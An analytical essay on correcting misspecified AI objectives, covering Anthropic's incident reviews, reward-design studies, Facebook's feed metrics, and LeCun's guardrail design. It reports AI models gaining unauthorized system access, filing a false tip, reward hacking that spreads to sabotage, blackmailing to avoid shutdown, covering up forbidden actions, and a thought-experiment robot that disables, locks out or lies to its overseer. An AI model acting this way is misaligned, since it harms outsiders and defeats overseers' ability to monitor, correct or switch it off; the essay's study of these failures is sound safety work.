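Anthropic had already had trouble finding more serious failures. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company came across the set in August while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed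 those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This result is reassuring about serious cases, as long as one Claude model can be trusted to recognize another's misconduct.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, worries about failures that people have trained systems to hide. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he imagines a software executive who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers start writing programs that fail silently, so the dashboard improves without any improvement for customers. Wentworth thinks that training AI on human ratings has the same effect, because it fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see. He considers it worse than other methods for that reason. He also points out that the system doesn't have to be cunning for this to happen, since training favors whatever mistakes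 raters overlook.

Fable 5.2's convincing descriptions of code it had not written fit his prediction. However, the executive's real mistake was relying on only one source of information. Anthropic found the false tip by reading a log of the model's actions rather than asking the model or its raters. Training on ratings hides much less from people who keep and check a separate record.

Some failures do not show up in any record. Wentworth quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who points out that someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different arguments and see which ones work, but someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice has no such result to check. Trial and error can teach a machine to persuade Bob, but it is hard to tell when a machine meant to advise him has failed.

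### Failing in the test

A language model wrote nothing but sexually explicit text after its programmers reversed the sign of its reward. Test-and-fix correction could work here because they found the problem when training ended, before they had given the model to anyone.

Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly but caused harm elsewhere. Wentworth argues that no laboratory test would have revealed that harm, because the test would have had to run for decades and on a large scale. In another of his examples, a person asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The generator works perfectly, and its owner shares the plans online without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. More tests of how well it generates power would not have revealed this danger. The system could have answered the question, but people may be unable to check a warning. A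 medieval lord who had never seen gunpowder would have had no easy way to tell whether an adviser who warned of an explosion was right.

Testing can also do harm. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly and Claude did have access. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, the access was deliberate. Anthropic notes that this was the institute's standard practice for cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is. All of these failures appeared in testing, as LeCun would want, but they still reached outsiders, just as they would have in deployment.

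### Stopping the system and finding the cause

Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations by the time it published the October report, and planned to keep access off until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It could do this at once because it runs the evaluations. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

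Ownership can also hinder correction. When LeCun cited Facebook's change of objective in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell added that the system operates inside a corporation that maximizes profit, so "we cannot switch it off". He was exaggerating, because governments can shut down a company's product, but the public cannot do so as quickly as Anthropic turned off its own tests. A machine might also resist being switched off, which would prevent correction.

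The Comet shows what happens when engineers act before they know the cause. An AI failure often has several causes. The four Claude incidents would not have happened if the partner had set up the tests properly. But Anthropic also found two faults in the models that correcting the setup does not fix. The models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

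Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another measure, a program that watches for models aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a sensible precaution, but it protects people only where someone has installed it. To address the cause of the behavior, the company has to change the models. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company says it is modifying their training.

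Anthropic also hired METR to investigate the four incidents independently. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. Air accident investigators, by contrast, have legal powers and do not need the manufacturer's consent.

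### Who has a reason to fix it?

Airlines and manufacturers have a reason to prevent crashes, because passengers will not board planes they think are unsafe. Leaded gasoline is again the contrary case. Workers who handled the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and within a year public health scientists were warning about exhaust fumes, so the harm was easier to see than Wentworth suggests. Decades of evidence were still to come, but people already knew enough to justify investigating further. The companies that sold the additive had no incentive to do so, and US regulators did not begin to phase it out until the 1970s.

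The false tip, like leaded gasoline, put outsiders at risk. It could have harmed a murder victim's family and wasted detectives' time, but none of them were Anthropic's customers. When the harm falls on outsiders, a company's motive to fix the problem has to come from its conscience, publicity or the law.

These motives have had some effect. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have paused some training and releases, slowed others, and offered some models to selected partners first. But neither company is stopping, and both have a strong reason to make corrections that let them continue and a much weaker reason to make one that would stop them from competing.

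### How fast is fast enough?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell answer the question of speed mathematically. They extend their model of a robot with an incomplete proxy by having a person review the world at regular intervals. At each review, the person can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

Without a further assumption, test-and-fix correction cannot guarantee any improvement. However close together two reviews are, the robot might raise ad revenue slightly between them while enormously reducing content diversity. This counts as progress on the proxy, so a person can be certain of avoiding a loss only by switching the robot off immediately (Proposition 3).

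They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it wastes no resources. It may still reduce diversity, but only if it uses all the freed resources to raise attributes the proxy counts. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per extra unit of resource spent on it. In the recommender example, an attribute with value s adds s to utility and uses s² of the resource limit, so its sensitivity is 1/(2s). At the starting point, (2, 2, 6, 6), revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 0.25, while diversity and well-being each have a sensitivity of about 0.08.

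By Theorem 3, if the proxy counts the most sensitive attributes, then every efficient change that raises the proxy also raises utility, provided the change stays close enough to the present state. This is because an efficient robot moves resources from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more. Revenue plus engagement is therefore a good proxy at (2, 2, 6, 6). Beyond (5, 5, 5, 5), diversity and well-being become more sensitive, so the designers should either switch to a proxy that counts those or stop.

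How often the designers must review the system depends on how quickly it changes the world. Proposition 4 guarantees improvement if the system's speed multiplied by the time between reviews is less than the distance over which Theorem 3 holds. When the recommender starts, that distance is at least 2, because the system cannot use up its spare resources any sooner and gains nothing by reducing anything until it does. If the designers review it every four weeks, it can move at up to half a unit a week. A system ten times as fast would need a review every 2.8 days.

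The guarantee can stop holding before utility reaches its maximum. For example, when the attributes are at (3, 3, 3, 8.5), utility is 17.5 out of a possible 20. Well-being is plentiful and the other three attributes are equally scarce. A proxy that counts only two of the scarce attributes might lead the system to take resources from the third, which would gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the designers can still reach the best state if the system also leaves every attribute outside the proxy unchanged. At each review, the designers would name the most and least sensitive attributes, here perhaps revenue and well-being, and let the system trade one for the other (Proposition 5).

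Neth objects that this defeats the purpose of a proxy. The designers left well-being out because they could not measure it, but now they have to know how sensitive it is in every state, which means measuring true utility as well. They also have to stop things they cannot measure from changing. Neth is criticizing the version that reaches the best state, but much of the objection applies to Theorem 3 too, because the designers still have to know which attributes are the most sensitive. A rough ranking would be enough, and people can often tell what is scarce without a formula. They are less likely to judge this correctly for things they have never thought to list.

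Neth offers a weaker rule. Under it, people build the best proxy they can, let the system optimize it, and stop it when things start getting worse. Then they look for a better proxy and repeat. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not the size of the change or why any attribute matters. But they lose the guarantees. Utility may fall from the first step, and then the rule only limits the loss.

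The rule also depends on how soon people notice the decline. Suppose the recommender has used up its spare resources and keeps taking equally from diversity and well-being to raise revenue and engagement. The designers stop it some time after it passes the best state. The table shows the utility when they stop it, for two speeds.

| Delay in stopping | System moves 1 unit a month | System moves 2 units a month |
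|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 month | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| 3 months | 19.1 | 16.5 |
| 8 months | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A short delay reduces utility very little, because gains and losses nearly cancel near the best state. But with a three-month delay, doubling the system's speed roughly quadruples the loss, from 0.9 to 3.5. After eight months, both systems have driven diversity and well-being to zero, and the designers' utility is below its original level of 16.

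Neth acknowledges that harm may appear late and that its cause may be unclear. Utility can fall because of a natural disaster or someone else's malice while the system is doing good, and stopping it would then make matters worse. An institution may also have legal reasons to keep going. The rule also assumes that a machine will let people switch it off. Neth does not take this for granted, but thinks it is easier to achieve than a perfect proxy for every state of the world.

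### One chance or many?

Wentworth argues that people will probably survive if test-and-fix iteration works for AI, so those who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the ways iteration could fail. The best-known are a sudden jump in capability, which would require the first system beyond it to be right from the start, and a system that behaves well in order to deceive people. He considers the objection that organizations have always hidden their problems and humanity is still here, and replies that humanity was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century technology.

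This is a reason to study such failures, but it does not show that they are likely. It also makes iteration sound all-or-nothing, when most of the seven conditions are matters of degree. For example, Anthropic could cut its 72 days to seven. Researchers can also build a dangerous fault into a small, harmless model and practice on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people can experiment as much as they like on AI too weak to kill everyone, but their methods must work the first time on AI strong enough to do so, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but conditions in space are different, and they cannot bring the probe back for repairs.

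Their argument requires an important difference between the systems people practice on and the first one able to take control. That difference may exist even if capability grows smoothly, because a system too weak to take control cannot show what it would do if it could. Fable 5.2 cheated far less on peralice's honeypot when the instructions mentioned a benchmark, so good behavior in one situation is already poor evidence about another. The weaker part of the argument is the sharp line it draws between AI that cannot kill everyone and AI that can. If power grows in small steps and is spread among many systems, people may be able to learn from a series of survivable failures, each somewhat worse than the last.

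Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people and organizations to adopt them. Adoption is slow, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, because institutions have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign them around it. If AI also takes decades to spread, engineers and regulators will have time to see what goes wrong in one hospital or power company before the rest adopt it.

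Slow adoption protects against failures that need many users to do great harm. It is less help with incidents like those of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, because that harm did not depend on customers adopting anything. Slow adoption is also not enough by itself. Leaded gasoline took years to spread, but its harm took longer to become undeniable, and by then it was in use all over the world.

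The failures so far have been survivable, as both sides would have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about machines more powerful than today's, so we cannot refute them by pointing to false tips and hacked companies. Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast is easier to check, because it depends partly on how cautiously companies and governments give AI control over things that matter.

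## Have corrections to objectives lasted?

LeCun's main example of a successful correction is Facebook's news feed. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years before 2019 and stopped using time spent in the app about two years before 2019. It had also limited the spread of clickbait and favored posts shared by friends over posts straight from publishers. LeCun pointed out that such measures often work by changing people's incentives, since a publisher who earns nothing from clickbait has no reason to produce it.

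Russell called it fortunate that Facebook could reset an objective that had already reached billions of people, and he assumed the new objective was just as fixed as the old one. Neither man disputed the other's facts. Deciding between their readings requires knowing how the new objective worked out, and the public learned little about that until 2021.

### What replaced clicks

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would now aim for "meaningful social interactions", and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Engineers had to turn that phrase into a score. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents, that a like counted for one point, a reshare without added text for five, and a significant comment for 30. Multipliers then adjusted the score according to how the people involved were connected.

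If 200 people liked a photo of a neighbor's baby and five of them wrote a significant comment, the photo would score 350 points, leaving out the multipliers. A post about immigration with 20 likes and 40 long, furious comments would score 1,220. The formula counted comments but had no measure of whether anyone was glad to have read them.

According to the Journal, Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe also told the researchers that the change had pushed parties toward attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new formula had raised the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 percent. LeCun was right that changing the objective also changes what publishers do, but here it made their behavior worse.

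Facebook corrected some of this. The Washington Post reported that from 2017 the feed counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero for the angry face in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and they were as active as before. This example supports LeCun's view because the fix worked without measurable loss to the company, though it took three years.

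Another fix met more resistance. In 2020 Facebook stopped using the likelihood of resharing to boost political and health posts. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend this change to other topics if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions, the metric Facebook had adopted to correct its earlier objectives.

The internal documents do not show how much harm the 2018 change did to society. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and political hostility in the United States was growing long before the feed existed. The best later experiment did not isolate the effect of the 2018 formula either. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed for about three months around the 2020 US election.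 These users spent less time on Facebook and saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. Critics later noted that Facebook had emergency measures against misinformation in place for part of that time, which may have made the ordinary feed look better than usual. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that the feed would have been harmless without an objective.

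The evidence since 2019 fits Russell's description of the pattern better. Facebook replaced one proxy with another, which failed in a new way. But he was wrong if he meant that the replacement would stay unchanged, because engineers kept adjusting its weights.

### Rewards that fit only one setting

Researchers usually design rewards for reinforcement learning the same way, by adjusting the weights until the results look better. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 percent said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. The team then watched 30 people design reward functions this way.

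The task took place in a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent was supposed to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They knew the true objective exactly, which is rare, and could have used it as the reward by giving one point for every step without hunger. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from that reward, but 97 percent of participants added other rewards to guide the agent.

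Fifty-three percent of them ended up with a reward function whose optimal policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the reward functions worked, compared with only 47 percent when the food and water were in opposite corners.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was the best state and being both was the worst, so they gave those states rewards of 1 and −1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. The optimal policy under these reasonable-looking rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps away, so the agent has only a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of arriving before it gets thirsty again. It then loses a point on nearly every step of the walk back, while an agent that stays at the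 water collects 0.3 most of the time. The CoastRunners boat circled its lagoon because its rewards added up in the same way. Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of participants, like this one, judged how good each state was, and only 30 percent mentioned that the agent would add the rewards up over time.

Repeatedly revising a reward function did not reliably improve it. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layout, 15 had already dropped another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. When the researchers tested one of these participants' first reward function with a common algorithm, the agent spent about 138,000 of a million training steps without hunger. With the participant's final version, it spent about 1,000. The final version may have suited the algorithm and settings the participant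 was using at the time. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that a reward function fits one learning setup at the expense of others.

They also used a computer to test 5,196 reward functions for the same game. When they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking of the reward functions was almost unrelated to the old one. The correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

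These were toy problems, most of the experts were students, and participants had only an hour. A company would test its reward function for longer and in more layouts. But it would also change its algorithms and settings more often than a participant could in an hour, and a hand-tuned reward function may need tuning again after each change. An agent's good behavior is evidence about the reward function and the learning setup together, not about the reward function alone.

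### A bad habit that spread

In language models, a flawed reward on one task can lead to harmful behavior on others. In a study published in November 2025, an Anthropic model learned to cheat on the kind of programming tasks that the company uses to train its commercial models, and went on to deception and sabotage. Fixing the flawed tests afterward would not have undone this, because the model had already learned behavior that extended beyond them.

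Wang and colleagues suggest that this kind of spread occurs because a model that exploits enough flawed rewards learns to represent the evaluator separately from the task and to look for the easiest way to satisfy it. That skill is useful wherever there is an evaluator. They conclude that ad hoc patches are not enough, since each patch removes one opportunity to use the skill but doesn't remove the skill itself.

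Both of Anthropic's remedies had limits. Training on human ratings improved the model's behavior only in casual conversation, so someone who had just chatted with it would have thought the problem was fixed. Giving the model permission to exploit the tests during training did more to stop the spread, but this does not stop a model from cheating on the tests, so developers who want code written without cheating still have to find and fix the tests' flaws.

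### Training on the test and training on the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest comparison of narrow and broad repairs. In 2025 Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes seriously misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When a model had to act alone in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction, about how an AI behaves in such a story. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

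The researchers then tried to repair Claude Sonnet 4 by training it on different sets of examples. The test combined three scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
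| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of good behavior in nearly the same situations had surprisingly little effect. In many of them, the model simply did its work and ignored the chance to misbehave. To get better examples, the researchers had a model write answers under instructions to think about honesty, rules and human decisions, then deleted the instructions before training on the answers. These answers showed the same good behavior but also explained it.

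The advice data in the last row was less like the test. In these conversations a person faces the dilemma and the model only helps them think, so it never practices resisting anything. Yet training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of practice, and the model also did better on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misconduct. This result depended on the quality of the advice. As a last step in producing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, only slightly lower than with no added training.

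Training directly on scenarios like those in the test reduced misconduct on the test but not on the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because developers lose a way of detecting a problem that remains. Anthropic had released a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained partly on imitations of the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, for which the company had switched to the broader methods.

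Those methods included training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, a large set of these documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, though none of the stories was about blackmail. Another experiment trained the model on well-behaved answers and varied the instructions that came before them. Misconduct fell even more when the instructions told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. A plausible reason is that the model learned to behave well whatever its instructions were, just as the other model, when given permission to cheat, had learned that cheating depended on its instructions.

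The improvement also lasted through further reinforcement learning, and models trained on the constitution stayed ahead of those that were not. But this was a gentle test, because the further training used tasks designed to make models less harmful. It does not show that good character would last through months of training on programming tasks with exploitable tests, and Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack there. Anthropic has used the methods on its commercial models since Opus 4.5, but one of those models, Opus 4.6, still cheated on 45 percent of impossible coding problems.

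### How far does good character carry?

At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) reported similar success in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, after rewarding models for good conduct in realistic situations instead of teaching them from documents. The trained models improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the fields covered in training, and the improvement held when people tried to undermine it. So good behavior learned through reinforcement learning can carry over to new situations, as bad behavior can.

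OpenAI did not release its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own to try to reproduce the result. They succeeded with one of OpenAI's open models but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their examples were not good enough to teach newer models much, and that these models had less room to improve. If they are right, the method is sound but needs better material as models advance, just as the advice to Claude helped little until it was rewritten.

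Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside the company's models, are less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both this and the May results can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that worked best after trying many versions of their training data, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens. There was also a hint in the May experiments that a model can learn a great deal about a character without fully adopting it. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude believes and when they asked "what do you think", and Opus 4.5 did too.

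Checking whether a correction has worked is also becoming harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. Until these are reliable, a developer may think a model has lost a bad motive when it has only stopped mentioning it.

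### Which repairs are worth making?

Fixing a symptom can be enough when the symptom is the whole problem. Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible, for example, to train a model directly against a particular trick that gets around its safeguards. But blackmail was a sign that the model did not know how to behave when acting alone, and suppressing it left the model just as unprepared for other situations.

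Changing the environment or the reward can remove the cause of a failure, and such a repair is often permanent. Facebook's angry-face reaction, for example, cannot promote a post while its weight is zero. But the repair covers only the loopholes that someone has found, and developers of language models are adding new training tasks quickly. Kutasov and colleagues warn that safety training that was once broad enough may no longer cover what models learn from these tasks. When they made ordinary safety exercises more varied by adding more elaborate instructions and a list of tools, the model improved faster on the blackmail test, even though it never needed the tools.

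Changes to a model's general dispositions have carried over to the widest range of new situations, which makes them the best answer so far to Russell's complaint that nobody can list every prohibition in advance. Developers have to instill them again in each new model and check that the training still works, so the changes are not permanent. Developers also still have to correct rewards. A company that teaches its model why cheating is wrong, and then rewards it thousands of times for cheating on badly written tests, is training it toward two different objectives.

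## Can built-in guardrails contain a wrong objective?

A developer who relies on training has to hope that good behavior carries over to situations nobody tried. LeCun proposes a different design, objective-driven AI, in which the system would predict the results of its actions before taking them. Permanent safety terms, which he calls guardrail objectives, would penalize harmful plans too heavily for the system to choose them. If this works, a mistake in the task objective would matter much less, because the guardrails would rule out the harmful ways of pursuing it.

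### A machine that looks before it acts

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, described five parts:

1. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the present state of the world.
2. A world model predicts the state that would follow from an action.
3. A task cost measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal.
4. Guardrail costs, which are immutable, rise when a predicted state is unsafe.
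5. A planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

Suppose the machine starts in state s₀ and considers taking the actions a₀, a₁ and so on for T steps. The world model, f, predicts each next state as sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), and the planner looks for the actions that minimize

C(s_T) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_T)

Here C is the task cost, which depends only on the final state, and G is the sum of the guardrail costs, which apply to every state along the way. A plan in which the robot runs over someone's foot therefore has a high total cost even if it delivers the coffee.

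For long tasks, LeCun would stack several levels of world models, each with its own guardrails. His example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level plans in broad steps, such as getting to the airport and catching a flight. Each step becomes the goal for the level below. For the airport step, that level works out how to get down to the street and find a taxi.

LeCun points out that the basic scheme is identical to model predictive control, which engineers have used for decades to run chemical plants. That is a good reason to take the scheme seriously, but the guardrails in a chemical plant are limits on temperature and pressure, which sensors can measure.

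### Why not train good behavior instead?

LeCun doubts that training can ever make language models reliable, and gives a calculation in the lecture to show why. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1 percent, a 1,000-token answer is right 37 percent of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this. But the formula holds only if a model never recovers from a mistake, and models now complete long programming tasks partly by running their code, finding the errors and correcting them.

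He made a better argument in a July 2025 interview, which appears in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). A language model in use gets its objective from the prompt, which he called a very weak specification because its effect depends entirely on how the model was trained. He said a machine of his design "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails".

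This design would fix one kind of failure. The game-playing program that ran past the coin had a correct reward, but the reward only shaped its habits during training. A planner with a correct task cost would predict that running to the end of the level leaves the coin behind and would choose another route. The design does not help when the machine faithfully pursues a wrong objective. A machine that can only pursue the objective people give it is the strictest form of Russell's standard model, so its safety depends on the guardrails.

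### From instincts to guardrails

The guardrails began as something like animal instincts. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed a hard-wired module, the intrinsic cost, that measures the machine's "discomfort". This module would lead a robot to avoid damage, extreme heat and a low battery, and might also lead it to seek people's company and praise and find their pain unpleasant. Another module, the critic, would learn to predict future discomfort.

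By 2023 LeCun was lecturing on the design under its present name, and the 2024 slides show the guardrails separately from the task. He told TIME that engineers should hard-wire the objectives so that the system cannot produce output that violates the guardrails. In August 2025, he responded on LinkedIn to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts. LeCun named submission to humans and empathy as two important guardrails and said engineers would add many simpler ones, such as not running people over.

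The submission and empathy terms can conflict. If a person orders the machine to hurt someone else, submission favors obeying and empathy favors refusing. An engineer has to decide in advance which term outweighs the other, and by how much.

The 2022 paper also seems to conflict with LeCun's best argument from 2019, that engineers can edit a machine's objective whenever it misbehaves. In the paper, he wrote that the intrinsic cost must not be changeable by learning or "external modifications", to prevent a drift toward bad behavior. He may mean only that the machine and its users cannot change it, while the manufacturer can correct it in the next version. That would stop the machine from tampering with its own guardrails, but a faulty guardrail would stay in place until the new version arrived.

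### The coffee robot locks the door

In Russell's coffee robot example, suppose that fetching the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1 percent chance that a person will switch the robot off first. Leaving the person alone lowers the robot's expected value by 0.01, while disabling them doesn't lower it at all. If engineers add a guardrail in the form of a penalty for harming the person, the robot leaves them alone once the penalty exceeds 0.01. LeCun is right that a small and obvious term removes the behavior Russell described.

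The threshold equals the chance of a switch-off multiplied by the value of the task, so it rises with the task's value. For a task worth 1,000, c has to exceed 10. Engineers could avoid this by making the limit absolute instead of attaching a penalty to breaking it. But an absolute ban on harming the person would still allow the robot to lock the door, which keeps the person away just as effectively without harming anyone.

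The table shows the cost of four plans under two sets of guardrails. The first set has a penalty of 5 for harming the person. The second adds another penalty of 5 for preventing anyone from reaching the switch.

| Plan | Harm penalty only | Harm and switch penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Disable the person | 5 | 10 |
| Lock the door | 0 | 5 |
| Tell a lie that persuades the person not to use the switch | 0 | 0 |

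The robot lies even with both penalties in place, because narrow guardrails leave gaps. Engineers could add a penalty for influencing the person's decision, but it would also penalize the robot for truthfully mentioning that it is carrying boiling water. A penalty for deception would be more accurate, but like other broad guardrails it takes judgment to apply, since the machine has to recognize deception.

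A guardrail is therefore an objective that people can misspecify, like any other. In the 2025 interview, LeCun said that designing guardrails so that the system avoids dangerous actions is "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one. The difficulty depends on what the machine can do. Engineers can probably list everything a robot could do to a person if it can only carry cups and open doors, but they cannot do this for a machine that can talk, write software and hire people.

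### Who decides what counts as harm?

A limit on how hard a robot arm may push needs only a force sensor. But to act with empathy, a machine has to recognize joy and pain, and nobody can write down a formula for those. The machine therefore has to learn part of the guardrail, even if engineers freeze that part afterward.

In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) tried to work out how someone might build the empathy that LeCun's paper mentions briefly. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame on five questions, such as whether nearby humans feel joy and whether anyone is in pain. A neural network would learn to predict the combined score, and engineers would then freeze it and install it in the cost module.

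Byrnes then imagines a machine that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin, so that they praise it deliriously for continuing the supply. The network might give this scene a perfect score, since the people are joyful, grateful and free of pain. In another example, the machine finds that films of happy people also score well. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain odd visual textures raise the score further.

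These are thought experiments, and Byrnes admits that he had to guess what LeCun meant, but they illustrate two places where learning can go wrong. The score network may misjudge scenes unlike those people rated, and the critic may misjudge plans unlike those the machine has tried. Both errors are more dangerous in a planner than in, say, a program that sorts photographs, because the planner searches for low costs and cannot tell when a low cost is mistaken.

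A calculation with invented numbers shows how search weakens a guardrail. Suppose a harm detector misses 1 harmful plan in 1,000, its misses are independent, and any harmful plan it misses beats the best safe one. A planner that considers 100 harmful plans has about a 10 percent chance of finding one that gets through. With the same detector, the chance rises to 63 percent for 1,000 harmful plans and nearly 100 percent for 10,000. Real misses tend to cluster, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

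Designers could penalize plans that are unlike anything in the machine's experience. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but he expects the obvious versions to cripple the machine's ability to learn and do research.

One commenter objected that the cost module would receive the world model's internal description of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the score network more reliable in unfamiliar scenes. However, people would then have to label internal descriptions they may not understand. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of its descriptions can change while the frozen guardrail still responds to them as before. Another commenter suggested training separate networks to translate the descriptions into ordinary text and slowing the world model's learning enough for people to keep up.

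LeCun's design does have an advantage here, as Byrnes accepts. Its world model and critic are separate, and engineers know where each is and what it does, whereas nobody knows where a language model's goals are, if it has any. If engineers could read the critic well enough, they could check what the machine is trying to achieve without needing a perfect cost function.

French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that LeCun dismissed doomsday security scenarios at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, by pointing out that email brought spam and people fixed that too. Spam is a good comparison, but it counts against an immutable guardrail, because spam filters are learned detectors that work only as long as their operators keep retraining them against opponents who search for their mistakes.

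### When the prediction is wrong

Even a perfect harm detector cannot respond to an injury that the world model fails to predict. LeCun allows for this by having the model generate several plausible futures, so that the planner can minimize either the average or the worst-case cost across them. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of a driver who slows down at an intersection in case another car doesn't stop.

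Suppose a shortcut reduces the task penalty by 0.1 but has a 1 percent chance of causing an injury, for which the guardrail adds a penalty of 5. If the machine plans for the average outcome, the risk of injury adds only 0.05, so it takes the shortcut. If it plans for the worst case, the injury adds the full 5, so it avoids the shortcut. But almost any drive through a city could injure someone, so a car that always planned for the worst case would never drive. The designers have to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the architecture doesn't determine it.

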